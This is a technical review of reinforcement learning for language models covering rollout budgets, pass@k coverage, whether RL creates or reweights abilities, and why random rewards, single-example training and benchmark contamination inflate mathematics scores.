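Training on the documents taught the model new facts but damaged its earlier training. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, an older version of the student, repaired most of the damage. Thinking Machines Lab argues that RL shapes behaviour but teaches new knowledge poorly. If so, mid-training can raise a model's maximum performance on a task that depends on knowledge it lacks, while more RL would be a slow way to do this.

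Preparing the model in the AIME experiment, which meant producing the 400,000 examples and training on them, took about seven times as much compute as the distillation that followed. A comparison that starts with a prepared model leaves out this compute. Mid-training doesn't always need a stronger teacher, since people can write the text, but in that experiment a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the examples for an 8-billion-parameter student.

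### Dividing up the rollouts

A developer can also keep the learning method and spend the rollouts differently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the budget as

C = Bₚ × n × M

where Bₚ is the number of problems in each update, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. With about a million rollouts and 32 problems per update, a developer could use 8 rollouts per problem and make 4,096 updates. With 512 rollouts per problem, the same budget would pay for only 64 updates.

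Cheng and colleagues compared such choices in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained with small groups of rollouts per problem improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. As the compute budget grew, the best group size increased, up to about 512 on problems that the model already solved 30–60% of the time. Groups of 2,048 brought no further benefit. The best group size was smaller on problems with pass rates of about 6% or less, because large groups wasted too many rollouts on problems that the model kept failing.

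On the easier set, varying the number of rollouts per problem changed the final result by 9.2%, while varying the number of problems changed it by only 1.9%. On the harder set the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%, and the best split between the two was less predictable.

One reason to prefer larger groups is interference, where an update that helps with one problem harms another. Even on the easier set, some problems ended training with pass rates near zero. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly.

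The choice of problems matters too. Training only on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row made it much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of them with easier problems mostly prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard ones. The number of problems also limits how many rollouts are useful. With 6,000 problems, performance improved up to 512 rollouts per problem, but with 500 problems, it peaked at 256 and 512 led to overfitting.

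A better split needs no teacher, and it can help a run learn faster and reach a higher level of performance, at least until the problems run out. Developers can't copy the best settings from one run to another, because Cheng and colleagues found that the most useful group size depended on the model and the problems, although the general trend was the same in all three models. They set the budget in rollouts rather than tokens because developers can't know in advance how long the rollouts will be.

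Developers can't expect to multiply the savings from all these methods. Larger groups and value functions both reduce noise, so a developer who uses large groups gains less from adding a value function. Mid-training and self-distillation both help with problems the model almost never solves, so using one reduces the benefit of the other.

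## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select existing ones?

Cheaper training is worth more if RL can teach a model to do things it could not do before. If a model's single-attempt score rises from 30% to 60% after RL, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent at problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL.

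### Counting problems solved at least once

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, follows from the model's pass rate p on a problem if the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Pass rate | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

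Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, count the c that succeed, and use the estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula gives 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The mean of the estimates over a benchmark is the model's coverage, the share of problems it solves within k attempts.

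Many studies set n equal to the largest k they report. At that k, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky success in 1,024 attempts counts as much as 1,000 successes.

RL can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower its score when it gets many, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt is correct. For example, a base model might solve the two problems in a benchmark 10% and 1% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average score with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But the trained model can never solve more than half the benchmark, and the base model's expected score is higher from 18 attempts per problem onward.

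### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover on multiple benchmarks. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with versions that other groups had trained by RL. They used six benchmarks and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Programming and visual mathematics problems gave similar curves, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

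The base models could also solve most of the problems that the RL-trained models solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model did not, and failed four that the base model solved.

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems with a pass rate below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The programming results are also unlikely to be due to luck, because a guess rarely passes a full set of unit tests.

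They also ran RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

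In the first 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy on new problems more than doubled while coverage barely changed. Coverage fell mostly later, when the model was still improving quickly on training problems but only slowly on new ones. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to almost 29 passes through the training set, so overfitting may explain some of the drop. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, and three of them left coverage of new problems marginally above the base model's. The evidence that RL added little coverage in these runs is therefore stronger than the evidence that RL must reduce coverage.

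Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RL can achieve, but that distillation from a stronger teacher can go beyond that limit. Their distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved substantially more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation in *Solving Without Stopping* usually changed coverage much less, so it doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a wider range of problems.

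### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disputed this conclusion in *ProRL*, reporting that prolonged RL can broaden coverage. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which shares two authors with *ProRL*, describes a further test of the *ProRL* model on nine tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. On hard graph colouring, where neighbouring points in a network must get different colours, prolonged training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. In graph colouring and two other tasks, the trained model also solved some problems that the starting model never solved.

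On other tasks, training reduced the range of problems the model could solve. On one that involves counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. The trained model gained just two points from the 1,023 extra attempts, so it must have been giving much the same answers each time. In a wider set of comparisons, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the RL-trained models could still solve 93–99% of the problems their base models could solve, but they lost more problems than they gained.

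Longer training can widen coverage on some tasks, but not in general. The gains tend to be largest where the starting model rarely succeeds. Mathematics benchmarks leave little room for such gains, because a good base model already solves most of MATH500 within a few hundred attempts.

### The same training, opposite results

Cheng and colleagues found both gains and losses of coverage in a single experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, which also derives the two scaling laws. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been fine-tuned, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run took 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each test question.

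| Benchmark | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1,024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
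| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Mathematics mostly shows the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, with better single attempts and lower coverage. But the AIME differences rest on only a few problems. After reinforcement learning, Qwen no longer solved two problems on the 2024 exam, but it solved two new ones on the 2025 exam. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that changes this lopsided would arise by chance half the time. The GPQA results are weak evidence of ability at this many attempts, because the questions are multiple choice. Someone picking at random among four options would get 99% of them right at least once in 16 tries.

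The rise on BoxNet, where the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is much harder to dismiss. After RL on mathematics alone, Gemma still solved all 16 problems it could solve before and solved 14 more, a split that would arise by chance about once in 8,000 trials. On one of the 14, the model failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 of 1,024 after it. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts are compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 0.29%, so RL raised the pass rate on this problem at least 250-fold.

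Gemma solved more BoxNet problems than before, but its single-attempt score fell. It produced 1,011 correct answers to the 14 newly solved problems and 2,819 fewer correct answers to the 16 it could already solve.

Training data also mattered. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its BoxNet coverage reached 67%, but its CodeContests coverage fell to 60.5%. It gained 12 programming problems and lost 22. One of the lost problems was well within the base model's ability, which had solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow.

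### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from Qwen before RL with 16 after it on each of 240 questions. They had another language model describe the strategy in each answer and group the answers that used the same strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used a faster binary search.

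This is weaker evidence of new strategies than it sounds. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 44% of samples of 16 answers, and one used 1% of the time will be missing from 85%. A second batch of answers from the unchanged base model would also contain some strategies that the first batch lacked.

Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a model in two stages. Given a problem x, the language model first chooses a strategy z and then carries it out. Its chance of success is

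P(success) = Σ π(z | x) × R(x, z)

where π(z | x) is the chance of choosing strategy z, R(x, z) is the chance of getting the right answer with it, and the sum covers the strategies that can work. RL on one problem also changes the choice of strategy on others. With a single training problem x, the effect on a new problem x′ is

π_after(z | x′) ∝ π_before(z | x′) × [π_after(z | x) / π_before(z | x)]ᶜ

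The exponent c measures how similar the two problems look to the language model. If c is 0, nothing carries over. If c is 1, each strategy's probability is multiplied by the same factor as in training and then rescaled so that the total is 100%. Here is an invented example with c = 1:

| Strategy | Training problem | Factor | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50% → 80% | 1.6 | 70% → 90% |
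| Listing cases | 40% → 15% | 0.375 | 25% → 8% |
| Drawing a diagram | 10% → 5% | 0.5 | 5% → 2% |

Training on the old problem has helped if algebra solves the new one. If only listing cases works, the model is now two-thirds less likely to pick the right strategy, and more training of the same kind could lower that chance until coverage no longer includes the problem. Coverage rises when training happens to favour a strategy that the new problem needs but the model rarely chose.

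The same mechanism could explain why identical training moved the two models in opposite directions on other tasks, since they began with different preferences. On a test of planning, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% and Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. In one of Qwen's new failures, the model made the correct call, as it had before RL, but then generated made-up exchanges with the tool and repeated the call.

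The mathematics proves that reweighting old strategies is enough to either widen or narrow coverage. It can't show that RL never creates a strategy, because the model assumes a fixed list of strategies. To keep the analysis simple, Cheng and colleagues also assume that the training problems don't interfere with one another.

### Agents that search

An agent can also fail because it has too few rounds of tool use. To find the nationality of a film's director, it has to search for the film, read the director's name, and then search for that name. If it can search only once, extra attempts won't help unless it already knows part of the answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k, T), the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts with at most T rounds of tool use in each.

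They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT, on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts. One copy learned by GRPO and another by SFT on model searches built from the dataset's annotations. The agent could search ten paragraphs per question. With 64 attempts and five rounds of search, the models solved this many test problems out of 100 in each group:

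| Problems | Before training | After RL | After SFT | RL gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 / 1 |

Zhai and colleagues interpret the last row as a real expansion of what the agent can do, and stress that its curve has the opposite shape to the one Yue and colleagues found. The model before RL scored slightly higher with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the RL-trained agent passed it at about four attempts, and the gap was still widening at 64.

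Five gains and one loss are too few changes to support a conclusion, though. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed problems would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time (exact paired test). Failing a problem 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve it, since a model with a 4.5% pass rate would fail all 64 attempts about one time in twenty.

The contrast with SFT is stronger. On the dependent searches, the RL-trained agent solved nine problems that the SFT-trained agent did not, while the SFT-trained agent solved one that the RL-trained agent did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Both agents trained on the same 200 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. RL also preserved variety. In 64 attempts at each problem, the original model tried an average of 40 different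 search sequences, the RL-trained agent 45 and the SFT-trained agent 15. But the SFT examples followed a narrow pattern, and more varied ones might have done less harm. The results also come from one small model and one search tool.

Even Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting. After RL, the agent got more correct answers from chains of searches of the same length. It did not learn to make longer chains, as both it and the original model stopped benefiting after two rounds. Zhai and colleagues call this expansion, while Yue and colleagues would probably call it better sampling, so the two groups disagree partly about terminology.

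### Supplying the missing success

When every rollout on a problem fails, GRPO gets no training signal from it, so a developer who wants to extend a model's coverage needs a way to get a first success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher's solutions. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem, then chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's worked solutions to those 20 problems, then ran GRPO on a wider set. They repeated the whole cycle twice more.

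Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. By subtraction, about 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were. These totals are approximate because one model's benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems, whereas Cai and colleagues count 86.

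The low starting scores cast more serious doubt on the gain. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model got 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, although Kim and colleagues measured 54.7% for a slightly smaller DeepSeek model. A tight limit on answer length, or some other feature of the test, may have hidden abilities the model already had, and the training may have partly uncovered them. Even if the gain is real, it came from combining a teacher with RL, so it doesn't show that RL alone would have found the solutions.

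### Combining skills the model already has

New abilities are often new combinations of old ones, and experimenters can test for these directly because they control which combinations a model is trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second, trained models on these pairs, and then tested them on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on chains of three, trained without pairs | Trained with pairs |
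|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice at linking two problems carried over to linking three. But models trained without linked pairs could already solve many of the three-problem chains, and the scores are averages over eight attempts, so they can't show whether any particular chain became solvable only after training on pairs.

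*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines combinations of skills that differ in structure and not just in length. The task was Countdown, which involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each expression is a tree of smaller calculations. RL improved the model on problems with more numbers and also on tree shapes it had not seen in training. Some lopsided trees stayed difficult even when they were no deeper than ones the model had mastered.

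Training on each skill separately works less well. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill trained separately. Accuracy often exceeded 69% on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. In most settings, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar gap on tasks with data structures, where models had to practise the combined tasks to learn how the skills interact.

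In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model had to combine facts stored in its parameters with facts in the prompt. RL produced this combined skill only when the model was already good enough at each component skill. When it was, RL did much better than SFT on examples of the combined task. RL can therefore combine existing skills into one the model was not using before, but these experiments give little evidence that it can teach a missing component skill.

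### What would count as a new ability?

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model's distribution already contains. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero and therefore gives some probability to every finite answer, including correct proofs that nobody has written yet. Zhai and colleagues define the boundary of a model's ability as the problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. By that definition, almost any problem whose answer can be written down is already inside almost any base model's boundary, so RL cannot add it.

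Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the boundary of a model's abilities depend on how many attempts are allowed. A problem that the model solves in 0.1% of attempts is probably outside the boundary at 256 attempts and probably inside it at 1,024.

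Sampling settings also affect which problems a model can solve. Yue et al. and Cheng et al. both sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, a common way to avoid nonsense. If the right strategy begins with a token outside that group, the model will never start with it, however many attempts it gets. RL could then turn an answer the model never gave into a common one by making that single token somewhat more likely.

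The more useful questions are how much RL changes the chance of success and whether sampling from the original model could achieve the same result. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task 82% of the time. The model could already do every step, but RL makes it reliable enough to be useful. Getting the same result from the original model would take about a million rollouts, or ten billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. It would also require a verifier to identify the successful rollout, and many real tasks don't have one.

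The difficulty for RL is finding the first success. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, then with 16 rollouts per group, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success, and the model would learn nothing from the rest.

Training on easier problems first can make the 20-step task learnable. The model solves a task with four of the same steps once in 16 attempts on average, so about 64% of groups contain a success. If practice on short tasks raises the success rate for each step from 50% to 80%, the model solves the 20-step task 1.2% of the time, and about one group in six contains a success. A model could improve a great deal this way without a teacher, provided the steps it practises in short tasks still work in long ones. *Composition-RL* found that they did for chained problems, while *OMEGA* found that skills practised separately often failed to combine.

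## Why can random rewards or one example raise scores?

A coin toss carries no information about whether an answer is right, so a model should learn no mathematics from rewards that depend on one. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a model's mathematics score by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pre-trained on extra mathematics, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. Shao and colleagues also tried several other rewards:

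| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An answer matching a wrong answer key | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The useless rewards often failed to raise scores on other model families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, the gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

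### Two million attempts at one problem

About six weeks earlier, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, had trained models on a single problem with its answer. One problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had trouble only with the last step, calculating the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gave 12.8, although 12.7 is closer.

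Training on this problem alone raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised it to 73.6%. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks show how much the effect depends on the model:

| Model | Before RL | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
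| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

The largest gains came from base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to answer questions. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been, started at 35.6 and gained only 1.5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore probably teaches much of what the base model learned from training on one problem.

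Training on one problem reduces the data needed but not the computation. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts each, so 2,000 steps took about two million rollouts. The model solved the training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. GRPO provides no learning signal from a group in which every rollout succeeds, but Wang and colleagues had added a bonus for varied output, which kept causing occasional failures. At a pass rate of 99.5%, about five of the 128 groups in each step would still include a failure. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the training problem contained a correct calculation surrounded by multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

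### Learning to finish an answer

The simplest explanation is that the model learns to present answers in a form the marking program can read. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem with this reward raised its MATH-500 score to 65.4%. That increase was 80% of the gain from rewarding the correct answer. On the six-benchmark average, the share was two-thirds.

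"Format" here includes finishing the response as well as putting the answer in the right place. Before RL, about 40% of the model's MATH-500 responses ended in repeated text, against about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues also had another language model look for the correct answer anywhere in each response. It found one in 35.8% of responses before training and 74.6% late in training, almost the same rates as the marking program found. So the untrained model rarely put a correct answer where the marking program would miss it. In many cases the model probably never reached an answer, and RL taught it to finish.

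Changing the prompt can produce much of the same improvement without training. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, compared with 79.2% after RL on that problem. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points for the same model. These results suggest that the usual starting score greatly understates what the model can do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several RL papers reported starting scores below official or standardised results. They argue that RL should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples, which requires no training.

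Format explains only part of the gain, because the choice of answer and problem also matters. With the sail problem, Wang and colleagues got 74.8% on MATH-500 using the original answer, 64.4% using a huge number the model never guessed, and 57.0% using 4, a wrong answer it could learn to give. Training on only the cube root from that problem gave an average of 30.0 across six benchmarks, barely above the 28.7 from a format reward on the full problem set. Rewarding the correct answer to a problem with several steps therefore raised scores more than format training did.

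### A bias in the update rule

Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping stops these pushes from cancelling out. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its old value, clipping blocks further pushes up but still allows pushes down. After a fall of more than 20%, it blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. In both cases, the remaining pushes move the token back towards its old probability.

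But a token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02. Corrections can therefore only push its probability back up after a fall, so on average it drifts upwards. The same is true of any token above about 0.83. A token at 0.5 can rise or fall by 20%, so its corrections roughly balance.

Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons in code without running it. Under useless rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues treat this as a case study of how a useful habit can become more common. A model without a useful habit to strengthen would gain nothing from the same bias.

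The size of this effect is in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found that clipping under useless rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that this isn't enough to improve scores. Wang and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 20 steps to make its output more varied, with no reward, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. If making output more predictable and making it more varied can both help, the model may have been so close to a better way of answering that many small changes would have moved it there.

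### Problems the model had already seen

Qwen may also have met the test problems in pre-training, which researchers call contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
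| AMC (US school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. This is strong evidence that it had seen much of the benchmark. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation because its score fell to zero on newer problems.

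Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five or ten steps each and tested it on 300 others. Since the answers often had long decimals, they gave partial credit for closeness:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here, a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (the full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero). With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts. Training with random rewards was unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

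Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from useless rewards. The audit supports this for MATH-500, but the arithmetic experiment changed the kind of problem as well as its novelty. Reasoning habits that help with competition problems may not help with long decimals. Contamination also isn't necessary for such a gain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a format reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Minerva from 8.1% to 17.6%, although Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that the 7-billion-parameter version had memorised that benchmark.

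They also compared each model's answers before and after RL. With random rewards, the overlap in wording was 0.60 on MATH-500 but about 0.25 on the new arithmetic, which they interpret as a sign of retrieval from memory. But correct rewards produced nearly the same contrast, 0.56 against about 0.2, so the overlap reflects the benchmarks more than the random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis to theirs, that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

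### Random rewards outside Qwen

A newer experiment, reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), weakens the idea that only Qwen responds to random rewards. The researchers replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens and decided the rewards by coin toss, but kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. After 500 steps, an OLMo 2 checkpoint's accuracy on held-out questions had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

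The training contained no problems and no information about correct answers, so the model must already have been able to solve the test questions. The instruction prompted useful behaviour, and some of the random updates reinforced it. Whether a model responds to random rewards may therefore depend on the checkpoint and the prompt as much as on the model family. *Checking the Checkers* describes the causes as unsettled, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

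### What changed inside one model

In September 2026, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the effects of RL inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the rescaled internal state at one layer, x̂ is the reconstruction, and z gives the strength of each of 12,288 directions, called features. TopK keeps the 32 strongest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the tokens that activate it most. Feature numbers don't match across separately trained autoencoders, so Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on data from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints. They could then measure how much each feature's average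 strength changed.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. Over 600 training steps of GRPO, most of the change was in about ten features and was largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas, while those that weakened responded to details such as the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

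The reward required a correct answer inside special tags or a box, so Du and colleagues scored correctness and format separately. They also tried adding the strengthened features directly to the starting model, without RL:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
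| After short RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Longer run: baseline | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Longer run: after 2,000 more steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Short RL more than tripled the score when answers had to be in the right format, but it raised correctness in any format by only 3.3 points, barely more than the difference between the two baselines. Adding the features reproduced the effect of short RL, but adding random directions did not.

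The longer run did add some reasoning ability, since correctness in any format rose by 10.8 points. The earlier plateau came from a falling learning rate, not from a limit on what the model could learn. The percentages fit a 120-problem test, which would make the gain 13 problems. If the two scores came from independent samples, a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence for better reasoning is modest too.

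Du and colleagues also found features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them cut accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But artificially activating the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only 6 points of RL's 34-point gain. RL seems to help the model sustain this activity throughout an answer, which a fixed addition to the model's activations can't reproduce. These causal tests gave clear results only at 1.5 billion parameters, although the formatting pattern also appeared in models with 3 and 7 billion.

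Finally, they examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token but got right after RL. Before RL, the model solved 23.5% of them on average with one random attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. RL had made existing solutions more likely in these cases, but the sample is small and favourable, since GSM8K is an easy benchmark and a single wrong answer doesn't show that a problem was hard for the model. Although the model solved all 29, up to about 10% of similar problems could still go unsolved in 64 attempts (95% confidence). The result also doesn't rule out gains in coverage on harder tasks, such as the planning problems where Cheng and colleagues found such gains.

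### Controls for the next experiment

Shao and colleagues used random rewards to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by more than 21 points, so a new training method that adds 25 points beats random rewards by less than 4. Researchers who claim that a reward taught a model mathematics therefore need to repeat the run with random rewards, keeping the model, prompts and number of steps the same.

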